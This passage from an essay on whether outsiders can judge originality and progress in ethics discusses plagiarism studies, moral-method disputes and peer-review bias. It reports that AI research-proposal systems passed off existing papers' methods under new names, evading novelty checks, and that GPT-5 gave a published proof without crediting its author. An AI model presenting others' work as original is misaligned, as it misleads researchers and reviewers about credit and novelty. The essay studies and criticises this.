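Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, tested what happens when experts presume that a text is unoriginal. Thirteen experts scored 50 AI-written research documents about language technology. An AI system wrote 36 for the study, using Si and colleagues' method, on topics that the experts had named as their own. The other 14 were examples that earlier researchers had published to demonstrate their systems. Scores ran from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a direct copy). A 5 meant that every part of the proposed method matched a part of one or two existing papers,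 and a 4 meant that the AI system had taken a significant portion from two or three papers without credit.

When an expert gave a 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi wrote to the earlier papers' authors and adjusted the score if those authors disagreed. Twelve of the 50 documents (24%) kept a 4 or 5 after the authors replied. Another six scored 4 or 5, but Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the authors. Counting those six would bring the total to 36%.

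One of the direct copies was a proposal that Si and colleagues had published as an example. It used the term "resonance graph" for what an existing paper called a "weighted adjacency matrix", and the other parts of the method matched too. The expert reviewers in the original study had not noticed. They worked in the same general field as Gupta and Pruthi's experts, but their task was to rate the idea, and nobody had told them to look for a source. This is a problem for a simple version of the dependence view, because a judge can know a literature well and still not recognise an idea from it under a new name.

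The study had no human-written proposals for comparison, so it can't show whether AI systems copy more than people do. Gupta and Pruthi also acknowledge that experts who expect copying may see too much of it. Their figures suggest this happened. Researchers who wrote the earlier papers replied about 18 suspected cases, and six of these ended up with a score of 3 or lower.

### When are two arguments the same?

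When a search turns up a related argument, the judge has to decide whether it is the same one, and the similarity can be hard to see. The statistician Nikita Zhivotovskiy and his co-authors had proved that a small number of points can approximately represent a whole convex set. GPT-5 directed them to a paper from 2000 about choosing between options when one has several goals. The paper looked so irrelevant that they could have taken it for a hallucination, but when they worked through the proof they found nearly the same idea. Their theorem was still new, because the number of points it needs for convex sets does not grow with the range of values involved.

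In 1963 Edmund Gettier published a well-known three-page paper against the view that knowledge is justified true belief. In one of his examples, Smith has excellent evidence that Jones owns a Ford. Smith infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, though he has no idea where Brown is. Jones doesn't own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and justified, but it doesn't seem to be knowledge.

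In 1948 Bertrand Russell described a man who looks at a stopped clock when it happens to show the right time. In the eighth century the Buddhist philosopher Dharmottara described someone who sees a swarm of insects above a fire that has not yet started smoking, mistakes the insects for smoke, and correctly concludes that there is a fire.

Whether Gettier's argument was new depends on what one counts as the argument. The kind of example was old, but Russell used the clock only to show that a true belief may fall short of knowledge. He did not say that it also refutes the definition Gettier attacked, which it does if the man had good reason to trust the clock. Gettier also explained how to produce such cases. A person can have good reason to believe something false, and therefore good reason to believe what she deduces from it. If what she deduces is true by luck, the case is another counterexample.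 A judge who compared only the examples would call Gettier unoriginal, but might not think of Russell at all if she compared only the stated conclusions.

A judge could treat two arguments as the same if whatever answers one also answers the other. Suppose a defender of average utilitarianism says that Hell Three is no objection because her theory ranks outcomes and doesn't tell people whether to have children. On her view, parents might have a duty not to create a miserable child even if the average would rise. That reply may answer Parfit's claim about what people ought to do, but it doesn't answer the paper on torment, which claims only that the outcome with the extra people is no better. By this test, the two arguments are slightly different. The philosopher of language can apply the test as well as anyone if she knows the replies. Otherwise, she can say only that the two cases look alike.

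### A known objection may have a known answer

Finding an objection in the literature doesn't settle the matter either. Alan Gewirth argued in *Reason and Morality* (1978) that anyone who acts at all must accept that everyone has certain rights, or else contradict herself. In outline:

1. When I act, I have some purpose that I regard as good.
2. I can't pursue any purpose without freedom and some basic well-being, so I must regard these as necessary goods.
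3. So I must claim a right to them, meaning that I must hold that other people ought not to take them from me.
4. My reason for claiming this right is simply that I am an agent with purposes.
5. Other people are agents with purposes too, so I must accept that they have the same right.

Most readers get stuck at step 3. A burglar needs a dark street, but he has no right to one. If the philosopher of language looks the argument up, she will find that eminent critics, including Alasdair MacIntyre and Bernard Williams, also denied that a right to freedom follows from needing it. She might conclude that the argument failed decades ago and reject a new paper that relies on it.

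But in 1991 the legal philosopher Deryck Beyleveld published *The Dialectical Necessity of Morality*, in which he sorts dozens of published objections to Gewirth's argument and replies to each. A follower of Gewirth can reply to this objection that Gewirth never claimed that needing something gives anyone a right to it. He was describing what an agent must think from her own point of view. The burglar could give up burglary and do something else, but nobody can give up freedom and still pursue any purpose. On this view, an agent who needs freedom whatever her purposes are can't consistently think that others may take it away.

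A judge would also be wrong to record the objection as answered, since most moral philosophers remain unconvinced. A critic can say that I can want others to leave me free without thinking that they ought to, just as a chess player wants her opponent to blunder without thinking that he ought to. Gewirth's defenders will reply that people need freedom in order to act, but don't need to win at chess. The critic may doubt that this difference is enough to show that I must think others ought to leave me free.

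The generalist can weigh each objection and reply for herself, but she can't tell just from reading one whether someone has already answered it. Beyleveld's book would help her a great deal, but he is one of Gewirth's defenders, and the book can't cover anything published after 1991. He also had to decide which objections were versions of the same one, and someone who knew the debate less well might have grouped them differently.

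### Encyclopedias, indexes and novelty checkers

Few arguments have a catalogue of objections and replies like the one Beyleveld compiled for Gewirth's. The philosopher of language would more likely start with the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, whose articles specialists write and referee. An article usually covers the main positions on a topic and the best-known objections. It is less useful for finding out whether anyone has already given a particular reply to an objection, because its author has to leave out most of the literature. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical works, includes far more and sorts it by topic, but she would have to read the papers to find out which arguments are in them.

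Clay and Ontiveros, in *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, want AI systems to do more of this work. One kind of tool would read a philosopher's draft and suggest relevant literature and objections. Another would relate positions to each other, as PhilPapers relates papers, to show a philosopher which views support or threaten her own.

In 2024, Noichl built a rough version of such a map in *The purpose of philosophical AI will be*, a prize-winning entry in AI Impacts' competition. He had OpenAI's GPT-4o pick out the positions discussed in 1,025 articles on the philosophy of AI and score each author's attitude to a position from −1 (opposed) to 1 (in favour). The map puts critics and defenders of the same argument close together but in separate groups. A judge could use something like it to find both sides of an unfamiliar debate quickly. However,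 the model found 6,059 distinct positions, nearly six per article, so it may have counted some views several times under different names. The scores also don't show whether an author's objection succeeded, only which side the author took.

Other tools are designed to check novelty directly. The system that wrote the proposals in Gupta and Pruthi's study searched an academic database for similar papers, compared the closest ones with each proposal, and discarded about 1% of proposals as copies. All the documents that the experts scored as direct copies had passed such a check. To find out why, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 existing papers as new proposals and tested how often two models could identify them as copies.

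| What the model had to work with | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and its source side by side | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The proposal and a database to search | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The proposal alone | 1.3% | 32.7% |

The models could usually recognise a copy when they were given the source, but did much worse when they had to find it. GPT-4o's advantage in the last row is probably because it wrote the disguised versions. Turnitin, the plagiarism detector that many universities use, caught none of the 36 copies that Gupta and Pruthi gave it. Every proposal in the test was a copy, so these figures don't show how often the models would have mistaken an original proposal for a copy.

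These models are from 2024, and later ones search much better. GPT-5 found the paper on problem 515 even though the paper shares almost no vocabulary with the problem, and Sawhney and Sellke did not see GPT-5 invent any references. People now also post failed searches on Bloom's website, to serve as what Sawhney and Sellke call a "soft certificate" that no solution has been published.

When a search finds no precursor, the chance that the argument is new depends on how common precursors are among apparently new papers. Suppose that 30 of every 100 such papers have a precursor, and that a search finds it for 20 of the 30. Of the 80 papers that pass, 10 still have a precursor. A judge who took a clean search as proof of novelty would be wrong about one in eight of them, compared with three in ten without a search.

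The tools can also reproduce earlier work without citing it. The computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question they had wondered about for years, and after some bad attempts it gave them an elegant proof of half the answer. They found the other half themselves. They then learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had put the whole result online nearly three years earlier, and that GPT-5's proof was the same as his. GPT-5 had not mentioned Alon, but it named the source when they later asked again in a fresh session.

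*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that AI-written reviews of papers focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty, compared with those of expert reviewers. Even careful checking can miss an existing answer the first time. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of unsolved research problems, used AI agents to audit whether each problem was still open, but later removed a question about groups after a second review found the answer already in the literature.

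### Mistaking a new argument for an old one

The specialist will recognise the torment objection within a paragraph and may then stop reading closely. Suppose the paper's last section shows that the usual amendment to average utilitarianism fails. That section makes the paper worth publishing, but a referee who has already decided that Parfit made the argument could miss it. The philosopher of language, who has never heard of Hell Three, would read the last section as closely as the rest.

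In 1930 the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad objected that if only total happiness matters, we ought to add people to a community even when this lowers its average happiness, as long as the total goes up. That is close to Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion. A referee who remembered Broad in the early 1980s might have thought that Parfit was repeating him.

But Parfit also showed how hard the conclusion is to avoid, using an argument unlike anything in Broad. Suppose we start with ten billion people at a welfare level of 100 and add ten billion others at 50, without affecting the first group. The added lives are well worth living, so this doesn't seem to make things worse. If we then bring everyone to 80, the average rises from 75 to 80 and the inequality disappears, which seems to be an improvement. So twenty billion people at 80 are apparently no worse than ten billion at 100. If we repeat these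 steps often enough, we arrive at an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living, without assuming that total welfare is what matters.

It is hard to know how often specialists make this mistake, because a paper they wrongly reject as unoriginal may never be published. The six scores that were lowered in Gupta and Pruthi's study are some evidence of it, since the experts saw copying where the researchers who wrote the supposed source saw at most a partial overlap. Specialists would make this mistake even if they had no bias against novel work, because they know more arguments than generalists do and so have more chances to see false matches as well as true ones.

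A referee can give an author some protection against having a new argument wrongly dismissed as old by naming the earlier text and saying which part of the argument it contains. An editor who knows no ethics can then compare the two, which isn't possible if the referee says only that the argument is well known.

### Can rediscovery be progress?

Most English-speaking philosophers in 1963 had not read Dharmottara, so his example did not add to their understanding of knowledge. Gettier's paper led to decades of work on the subject. If progress means that a community of inquirers comes to know or understand more, then Gettier's paper would have been progress even if he had only repeated Dharmottara's example.

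Sawhney and Sellke's searches produced no new proofs of the ten problems, but they were similarly useful because mathematicians can now stop working on questions that others had already answered. When Google DeepMind had Gemini go through 700 problems listed as open, the model found more old solutions than new ones. Quanta Magazine reports nine old and four new, while *From Solvers to Research* reports eight and five.

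Rediscovery can also be evidence for an argument. If two people reach it independently, it is a little less likely that either was misled by some peculiarity of their own. This would apply to a human author who had never read Parfit, but not to GPT-5's version of Alon's proof, because the original was probably in the model's training data.

Tai's paper is a less fortunate case of rediscovery. Other researchers have cited it more than 500 times, so it evidently met a need, but they could have found the method in any calculus textbook, along with how large its errors can be. Likewise, an author who rediscovers an argument in ethics, and readers who learn it from her, start without the objections and replies that the original has already received.

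To decide whether a rediscovery is progress, a judge needs to know whether ethicists still remember the original. With a good search engine, she might learn that somebody published an argument in 1887, but not whether today's ethicists have heard of it. Population ethicists all know Parfit's objection, so they learn nothing from a paper that only repeats it, even if a philosopher of language learns a lot.

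## Can a judge stay neutral about ethics while judging progress in it?

Even if a perfect search engine showed the philosopher of language every objection to a paper and every reply, she would still have to decide which replies were good. The separation view assumes that she can judge them by the same standards of reasoning she uses in her own field, without taking sides in ethics. But standards for good ethical reasoning may already contain ethical commitments.

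### No view from outside

In *Objectivity and Truth*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1996) gives the best-known argument that nobody can assess morality from outside it. He criticises philosophers who claim to judge morality as a whole from non-moral premises. He calls them "archimedeans", after Archimedes, who said he could move the Earth if he had somewhere to stand. A typical archimedean agrees that genocide is wrong but denies that it is "objectively" wrong.

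Dworkin argues that that denial is itself a moral claim. When people say that abortion is objectively wrong, they usually mean that it would be wrong even if nobody thought so. Someone who denies this implies that there is no moral objection to abortion in societies that approve of it. Arguments that morality is empty also need moral premises. For example, some people argue that nobody ever acts wrongly because prior causes determine everything we do. This follows only if it is unfair to blame people for what they couldn't help.

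Dworkin's argument can be extended to referee reports. Suppose the philosopher of language reads a paper on abortion, finds the arguments on each side equally good, and rejects the paper on the grounds that the question has no right answer. That claim is not neutral, because it contradicts both the view that abortion is wrong and the view that it is permissible, and it needs an argument as much as they do. If she just can't decide between the two views, she should say that she is uncertain.

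Dworkin also thinks that the standards for reliable belief depend on the subject. If millions of people claimed to have seen unicorns but disagreed about their size, we would doubt them all, because real unicorns would have caused more uniform reports. The philosopher Gilbert Harman proposed that any belief is reliable only if the best explanation of why we hold it refers to the fact we believe in. Dworkin accepts something like this test for beliefs about physical objects. But moral facts don't cause beliefs the way unicorns would, so the test would rule out the belief that slavery is wrong. Dworkin is surer that slavery is wrong than that the test applies to every subject. If he is right, a judge needs some moral beliefs to tell whether standards from another field suit ethics.

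Blackburn (1996), who thinks that moral judgements express attitudes, agrees that it takes a value to undermine a value. But he defends a kind of inquiry into ethics that takes no side in moral disputes. It aims to explain what people are doing when they make moral judgements and why those judgements motivate them. He points out that philosophers who share his view "aren't in favor of genocide". A judge could likewise describe a moral debate without joining it, but she would also have to evaluate a paper's arguments to say whether it advances the debate.

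### What a judge can assess without taking sides

Dworkin's argument still allows a lot of neutral judging. A Kantian and a utilitarian can agree that an argument is invalid, that its author uses "harm" in two senses, or that two of its claims conflict. Dworkin says that even the most thorough sceptic has to rely on some beliefs about good reasoning. These need not be moral beliefs.

In *How moral philosophers can help society*, Mintz-Woo (2025) distinguishes two kinds of moral expert. A "Strong Moral Expert" knows which moral theory is correct and can work out what follows from it. A "Weak Moral Expert" knows several theories that philosophers take seriously and can work out what follows from each, but doesn't know which is correct. He thinks moral philosophers are weak experts, and that their understanding of these theories can grow even if they never agree on one. A judge could recognise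 that sort of progress without favouring any theory.

There is also some experimental evidence that judges can score reasoning without favouring a conclusion. For *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning in AI systems, 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote scoring guides for 1,000 dilemmas. Each guide lists and weights at least 20 things that a response should or should not do. To check the guides for bias, six experts wrote arguments of about 500 words on 30 of the dilemmas, each for a randomly assigned conclusion, and five other experts argued for the opposite conclusions. When an AI system applied the guides, the good arguments averaged 0.53 on one side and 0.55 on the other, which was not a statistically significant difference.

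This shows less neutrality than it seems to. The researchers chose dilemmas with more than one defensible answer, and few people find either side outrageous. Some guides could also favour one side and some the other, and those biases would cancel out in the averages. The guides themselves contain ethical commitments. About 39% of the items concern whether the response identifies the relevant moral considerations, and another 8% concern whether it avoids illegal or harmful advice. Someone who thinks we should break unjust laws might want to change some of those items.

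People may not disagree much about which considerations are relevant, though. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) had AI models write their own guides for 100 of the dilemmas, and the best models included 89% of the points in the human guides. The models learned from human writing, so the overlap is not independent confirmation, but it suggests that much of what the human guides contain is common knowledge. Philosophers disagree more about how much each consideration should count.

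### How a method can favour a conclusion

The same is true of evidence for moral theories. Peter Singer, perhaps the best-known living utilitarian, thinks many of our intuitions about particular cases are leftovers from evolution and culture, and that we should be ready to discard them. Frances Kamm, a leading critic of consequentialism, builds her theories from intuitions about many imagined cases. She advises philosophers not to dismiss an intuition just because it conflicts with a simple principle.

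This disagreement about method affects which moral theory is judged best. Utilitarianism has one simple principle but conflicts with many intuitions about cases, such as the intuition that a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five. The more weight those intuitions are given, the worse utilitarianism does.

Judges can also disagree about how much simplicity matters. In Thomson's loop version of the trolley problem, the side track loops back and the trolley stops only because it hits the one person. To explain why we may still divert it, Kamm distinguishes between acting *because* something will happen and acting *in order to* make it happen. We divert the trolley because it will hit the person, since diverting it would otherwise be pointless, but we don't divert it in order to hit him. A judge who values fit with cases may see this distinction as a discovery, while a judge who values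 simplicity may see it as a patch on a failing theory. The philosopher of language could understand the distinction perfectly and still not know which judge to agree with.

A third choice of method concerns debunking explanations, which are meant to discredit a belief by showing where it came from. Dworkin imagines scientists proving that people always act from self-interest, even in forming their moral views. Suppose you are rich and believe that justice requires higher taxes on people like you. The proof implies that some hidden selfish motive led you to this belief. If you agree with Kant that acts have moral worth only when done out of respect for reason, the discovery is devastating, because it means that no one's acts have moral worth. But if you think we should do what makes people happiest, you have no new reason to change your mind, since the taxes would make people just as happy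 as before.

So what a debunking explanation shows depends partly on what morality is about. A judge can check the psychology without any moral views, but she sometimes needs them to tell whether the explanation gives us a reason to give up the belief.

### Two judges, one paper

These choices can lead equally skilled judges to rate the same paper very differently. In 1972 Singer argued that if we ought to rescue a child from a shallow pond at some sacrifice to ourselves, we also ought to help people who are dying far away. Suppose a new paper argues that spending $5,000 on a watch, when the money would have saved a child's life abroad, is as bad as letting a child drown to avoid ruining a $5,000 watch.

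Two judges read it. Both know the literature, both find the argument clear and valid, and both agree that it is seriously wrong to let the child drown. The paper convinces them that two claims they had found plausible can't both be true:

- There is no important moral difference between the drowning child and the distant one.
- Buying the watch is not seriously wrong.

One judge mainly trusts general principles, and the other mainly trusts her judgements about particular cases. The table shows how confident each might be in the two claims before and after reading the paper, assuming they had previously treated the claims as unrelated.

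| | Judge who trusts principles | Judge who trusts cases |
|---|---|---|
| No important difference between the children | 90% → 78% | 70% → 10% |
| Buying the watch is not seriously wrong | 60% → 13% | 95% → 85% |

The judge who trusts principles had given a probability of 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% to both claims being true, which the paper rules out. That leaves 46%. She had given 36% to there being no important difference and the purchase being seriously wrong, and 36% is 78% of 46%. The same calculation gives the other figures.

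She will report that the paper makes a strong case for a surprising conclusion. The judge who trusts cases will report that the two children must differ in some important way, and that the author should have looked for the difference. Neither judge has made a mistake in reasoning, and neither can correct the other by pointing to an article she hasn't read.

The paper might add that we care less about distant children only because our ancestors lived in small groups and could not help strangers far away. The judge who trusts principles may find this convincing. The other judge can reply that our concern for the child in the pond has an evolutionary explanation too, and that nobody takes this as a reason to let her drown. The paper can discredit one reaction and keep the other only by assuming that distance doesn't matter morally, which is what the judges disagree about.

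They can still agree that the paper exposes a conflict between two popular beliefs. Both can call it an advance if progress means a better understanding of what our beliefs commit us to, but they will disagree if progress means getting closer to the truth about what we owe to strangers.

### Reflective equilibrium

The usual way to deal with such conflicts is reflective equilibrium, a method John Rawls outlined in 1951 and named later. We start with principles that seem plausible and with judgements about cases. Where they conflict, we revise whichever seems less credible, then check whether the change causes conflicts elsewhere. We continue until the principles and judgements fit together and help explain each other. Dworkin recommends much the same approach, and says that none of our opinions should have an automatic veto over the rest.

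A judge can use this as a standard to criticise an author who ignores an obvious counterexample, or who adopts a principle for one case and drops it in the next. But both judges of the watch paper can meet the standard. One gives up the belief that it is fine to buy expensive watches, while the other keeps it and adopts the principle that we owe more to people near us. Each may then have to change other views, such as those on taxes or foreign aid, but both can end up with consistent beliefs.

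Carlsmith notes that philosophers who use reflective equilibrium give intuitions "substantive but finite" weight and may also count the simplicity of the principles, yet can endorse different ways of fitting everything together. We could try to set the weights by reflective equilibrium too, adjusting them until they fit our other beliefs. But then we would need to decide how much that fit should count against our confidence in the original weights.

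Consistency alone also can't rule out bad theories. Someone could make all his beliefs consistent with the principle that suffering doesn't matter on Tuesdays. Nearly every judge would rightly reject his theory because she is sure that suffering on Tuesdays is bad, not because of any fault in his logic.

Mintz-Woo wants philosophers to explain what different theories imply and members of the public to decide which theory and implications they could best accept. For example, a philosopher could explain what a concern for pleasure implies about eating meat, and readers would decide how much weight to give pleasure. A referee could likewise give an honest and useful conditional verdict, such as "This succeeds if we should distrust our intuitions about distant strangers." But the editor still has to accept or reject the paper, which means deciding whether the condition is true or whether a conditional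 result is worth publishing.

### Grading competence, not agreement

The graders on Bentham's Bulldog's escalating ladder are supposed to avoid this problem by grading competence rather than agreement, so a Kantian should give a high score to a brilliant defence of utilitarianism. Teachers regularly do the same when they give top marks to essays whose conclusions they reject.

The exception for wildly wrong answers is easy to apply to Bentham's Bulldog's example, someone who concludes that the Earth is flat, but graders will disagree about which answers in ethics are that bad. A Kantian might think that anyone who would let the surgeon kill the healthy patient must have made a mistake, while a utilitarian might think the same of someone who would let five people die. If the graders use the exception often, their moral views will influence the scores, but if they never use it, they may have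 to give full marks to the theory about Tuesdays.

Even perfectly neutral grading would not show who is right. If the ideal Kantian and the ideal utilitarian are equally good philosophers, as Bentham's Bulldog concedes they might be, they will get equal scores, much as the opposing arguments did in *MoReBench*. Bentham's Bulldog hopes that this won't happen, because enough competence in philosophy may let a person see that some moral theory is true, just as enough competence in biology lets a person see that the theory of evolution is true. But competent biologists, who have fossils and DNA to examine, have largely converged, while competent moral philosophers have not. The comparison therefore gives us little reason to expect that more competence would make moral philosophers agree.

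### Choosing a method by its track record

The researcher Carl Shulman has proposed a way to choose between methods without relying on anyone's moral views. As Bentham's Bulldog describes the plan, developers would train several superintelligent AI systems to reason in different ways. The systems might differ in how much weight they give to intuitions, how much they value simplicity over fit with the data, or whether they trust intuitions about cases more than intuitions about theories. The developers would test them on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and then put ethical questions to the systems that did best.

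Shulman told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that he expects AI advice to extend to subjects we now treat as matters of subjective judgement, including philosophy. He thinks progress on hard social questions is possible partly because some people are measurably better at forecasting than others. The plan extends this idea to methods, and we could choose human judges in the same way. If people who value simplicity made much better forecasts, that would be some reason to side with the judge who trusts principles.

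Bentham's Bulldog thinks this may be the most promising plan, but acknowledges that the right way to reason about ethics may be different from the right way to reason about science. A simple theory that fits the data may be enough in science, while in ethics we may also need the right starting intuitions. Suppose two systems reason identically except that one gives weight to intuitions about rights and the other ignores them. They would give the same answers about prime numbers and next week's weather, so we couldn't use such checkable questions to decide which system to trust about the surgeon.

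Harman's test is another example of how the plan could go wrong. A system that accepted only beliefs with the right kind of causal explanation might do very well in physics. If it applied the same rule to ethics, it would conclude that we have no reliable moral beliefs. We could accept that conclusion or decide that the rule doesn't apply to ethics, but we couldn't tell which to do from the system's record in physics.

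*MoReBench* provides some evidence about current methods of this kind. The AI models' results on mathematics, coding and science tests did not predict how well they did on its moral dilemmas. But those models were from 2025 and far from superintelligent, and their scores depended on what the experts had put in the guides. The result does not rule out that success on checkable questions could help in choosing between more advanced systems.

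A commenter on the essay at Forethought worried that ethics may be different, and someone defending the plan proposed testing the systems on philosophical questions whose answers we are confident about. The commenter thought this was better, but said we should also ask whether a system's basic rules of reasoning seem plausible in their own right. Treating that as just another question with a right answer, the commenter added, seems to dodge the question of how we decide which answers are right. We could probably agree to include "torturing people for fun is wrong" in the defender's test, but a test made up only of such questions might not distinguish Kantians from utilitarians, and including the surgeon case would mean choosing a side.

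### Philosophy for humans

Carlsmith questions whether there is a single correct method. One of his examples is whether we may use pigs in medical experiments, which our existing moral practices don't clearly settle. People could extend those practices in several ways, and he thinks there may be no objectively correct one. We might still care about extending them in a particular way because it is ours, even if we can't say exactly what it is.

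He contrasts this with predicting whether a new technology is safe. Different alien species might converge on similar ways of predicting safety, because whether a technology is dangerous doesn't depend on who assesses it, but they might not converge on how to treat pigs. If they wouldn't, teaching an AI system to do ethics may be less like teaching it physics and more like bringing it up in a culture. Shulman's plan might then select a system that reasons very well but extends our moral ideas in ways we would reject even after careful reflection.

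On this view, a judge of progress in ethics has to share the way of reasoning whose results she is judging, or at least understand it very well, so she can't be a neutral outsider. But humans also reason differently from one another, as the two judges in the watch paper show. Carlsmith compares asking whose version of philosophy an AI system should follow to asking whose values it should have. He doesn't try to answer either question, and he leaves open whether ethics has an objectively right method.

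### Commitments are not expertise

Even if Dworkin is right that nobody can fully assess ethical reasoning without moral commitments, it doesn't follow that the judge has to be an ethicist. The philosopher of language already believes that suffering is bad, that slavery is wrong and that we should save drowning children. She didn't get these beliefs from journals. To argue that we should trust some moral convictions more than any sceptical argument, Dworkin asks his readers whether it might be fine to torture a young child for fun, a question they can answer without having read any ethics.

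Expertise doesn't guarantee the right commitments either. Mintz-Woo's weak expert knows the main theories and what they imply, but may not know which is true. If the two judges of the watch paper spent another ten years reading, they might both become better at defending their verdicts without getting closer to agreement.

Defenders of separation therefore have to concede that the philosopher of language judges ethics by moral beliefs as well as logic. They can still say that she has as much right as anyone to rely on those beliefs. Specialists may have better moral beliefs because they have thought about them for longer, but that needs separate evidence, since it doesn't follow from the fact that judges need moral beliefs.

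Reading some ethics would still help her notice where her own commitments affect her verdict. If she has never read a philosopher who distrusts intuitions about cases, she may think the watch paper overlooks an obvious counterexample, when its author chose to give it little weight. She could learn about that disagreement in an afternoon, from one good article by Singer and one by Kamm. An editor could also send the paper to two referees who disagree about method. If both recommend it, their verdict probably doesn't depend on how much weight either gives to intuitions about cases. This works only if the editor knows where the referees stand, which is hard to tell from a report that presents every judgement as a matter of logic.

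## Do reviewers from inside a field judge better than outsiders?

An editor choosing referees for an ethics paper rarely knows how well they judge. Large funding bodies can find out more about their reviewers, because they keep thousands of past verdicts that researchers can compare with what happened later. Most studies of this kind are about medicine, and almost none of the evidence concerns moral philosophy. The closest evidence comes from a sociologist who watched panels decide which scholars to fund.

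### The "problem discipline"

Michèle Lamont interviewed more than eighty panellists from five American funding organisations and observed three interdisciplinary panels for her book *How Professors Think* (2009), according to Medvetz's *Opening the Black Box of Intellectual Autonomy* (2013). The panels brought together people from several humanities and social sciences, so most of the panellists judging a philosophy proposal were not philosophers.

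The U.S. Intellectual History Blog's *Do Intellectual Historians and Philosophers Play Well Together?* quotes an interview about the book in which Lamont called philosophy a "problem discipline". She said philosophers don't believe other people are qualified to evaluate their work, and think their subject is more demanding than others. The other panellists often discounted what the philosophers said as misplaced intellectual superiority. History, by contrast, won more awards than any other discipline in the competitions she studied. Historians share a sense of what careful work looks like and believe they can convince others of it.

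The philosophers on these panels held something like the dependence view about their whole discipline. Lamont's study can't show whether they were right, because she examined how panellists reach decisions, not whether the decisions are good. The outsiders may have failed to recognise excellent proposals, or they may have noticed that the proposals didn't explain why the research mattered.

Lamont (2009) adds in *Disciplinary pecking order, what defines theory, what is a philosopher* that programme officers had to remind panellists to "be kind" to philosophy. She allows that philosophy may have been isolated because of who was on the panels, since analytic philosophers have more contact with psychologists, linguists and legal theorists than with literary scholars. Even so, she says, panellists singled out philosophers for failing to explain why their research was significant. A commenter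 with a background in philosophy replied that this might also depend on the audience, because many of his colleagues are more comfortable talking to neuroscientists than to historians.

The philosopher John Holbo thinks other scholars misread philosophers' manners. In *Philosophy: Mind and Manners* (2009), he imagines someone telling a speaker that her central premise could mean four things, of which two are logically false, one is empirically false and one is too trivial to support her conclusion. Philosophers hear this as a normal way to start a conversation, while people from other humanities departments hear an attempt to humiliate her. An anthropologist objected that her department questions speakers just as hard, and that manners at talks are irrelevant to written proposals. But panellists also discuss the proposals with each other, and if they dismiss a philosopher's objection because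 it sounds arrogant, the panel doesn't benefit from the philosopher's knowledge.

The exchange began when Harry Brighouse, a political philosopher, posted part of the interview in *Michèle Lamont on Philosophers* (2009). In a comment on Lamont's post, he says that many humanities proposals make moral claims about how societies or personal relationships should change. He often finds it obvious that their arguments are flawed and that the applicants have not read the work in ethics that would have helped. This is one of the few reports of an insider judging ethical arguments by outsiders. Brighouse admits that readers have to take his word for it, since he won't name the applicants. It is also unclear how many of the flaws he noticed because he knows the ethics literature, and how many the philosopher of language would have noticed too.

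Lamont warns against assuming that panels elsewhere work like the American ones. In *Revisiting How Professors Think across National and Occupational Contexts* (2013), she notes that small academic communities often favour their own members. Finland adopted a review system that brings in foreign reviewers to counter this. Specialists in population ethics are also a small community. A referee who knows the field well enough to spot a missing objection may also recognise the author of an anonymous paper, and may want that author's side to win.

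### Better informed and more biased

At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), committees of scientists score grant applications, and the agency funds them roughly in order of score. The economist Danielle Li measured the effects of expertise and bias on these scores. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), Li concludes that reviewers are both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area.

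Li's earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), uses almost 100,000 applications to estimate how close reviewers affect an applicant's chance of funding. Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists get more citations, so their applications would tend to succeed with close reviewers even if those reviewers made no difference. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by equally many committee members, but by different numbers of permanent members, who have more influence than temporary ones. Each additional permanent member who was close to an applicant raised the applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, about as much as improving the application by a quarter of a standard deviation.

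That could be bias or good judgement, so Li also needed a measure of quality that covered the applications NIH had rejected. Applicants often do much of the research before they apply, and publish it whether or not they get the grant. Li therefore matched the titles of applications to papers that the same people published soon afterwards, and counted the citations. She found signs that close reviewers were both biased, which by itself would lead them to help strong and weak applicants alike, and better informed, which by itself would lead them to help the strong ones and hurt the weak ones.

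A biased insider can still be worth having as a reviewer. Suppose a committee has 50 good proposals and 50 bad ones and asks four reviewers which to fund.

| Reviewer | Good proposals recommended | Bad proposals recommended | Share of recommendations that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| Unbiased insider | 45 | 5 | 90% |
| Mildly biased insider | 48 | 20 | 71% |
| Strongly biased insider | 50 | 40 | 56% |

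The mildly biased insider recommends as many bad proposals as the outsider, but she recommends so many more good ones that her advice is better overall. The strongly biased insider knows as much as the mildly biased one, but her advice is worse than the outsider's.

At NIH, reviewers' knowledge improved funding decisions slightly more than their bias harmed them. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) reports Li's estimate that excluding reviewers whose work is close to the applicant's would lower the average quality of funded projects by around 3%.

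The other reviewers in Li's study were hardly outsiders. NIH organises its committees around themes such as "Clinical Neuroplasticity and Neurotransmitters", so they would still have been experts on something nearby. The equivalent in ethics would be to exclude everyone who had cited the author and keep the other ethicists. A defender of the separation view therefore can't infer from Li's estimate that outsiders, such as philosophers of language, would do almost as well if they replaced all the ethicists.

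### Do insiders mark their own field up or down?

Li found that reviewers favoured applicants close to them, but Kevin Boudreau and colleagues found the opposite in an experiment reported in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016). They ran a competition for medical research proposals at a leading university and randomly assigned proposals to evaluators, producing 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, and also to highly novel ones.

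*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) reports a similar pattern in ordinary grant review, where reviewers knew who the applicants were. Reviewers who rated their own expertise more highly tended to judge more harshly.

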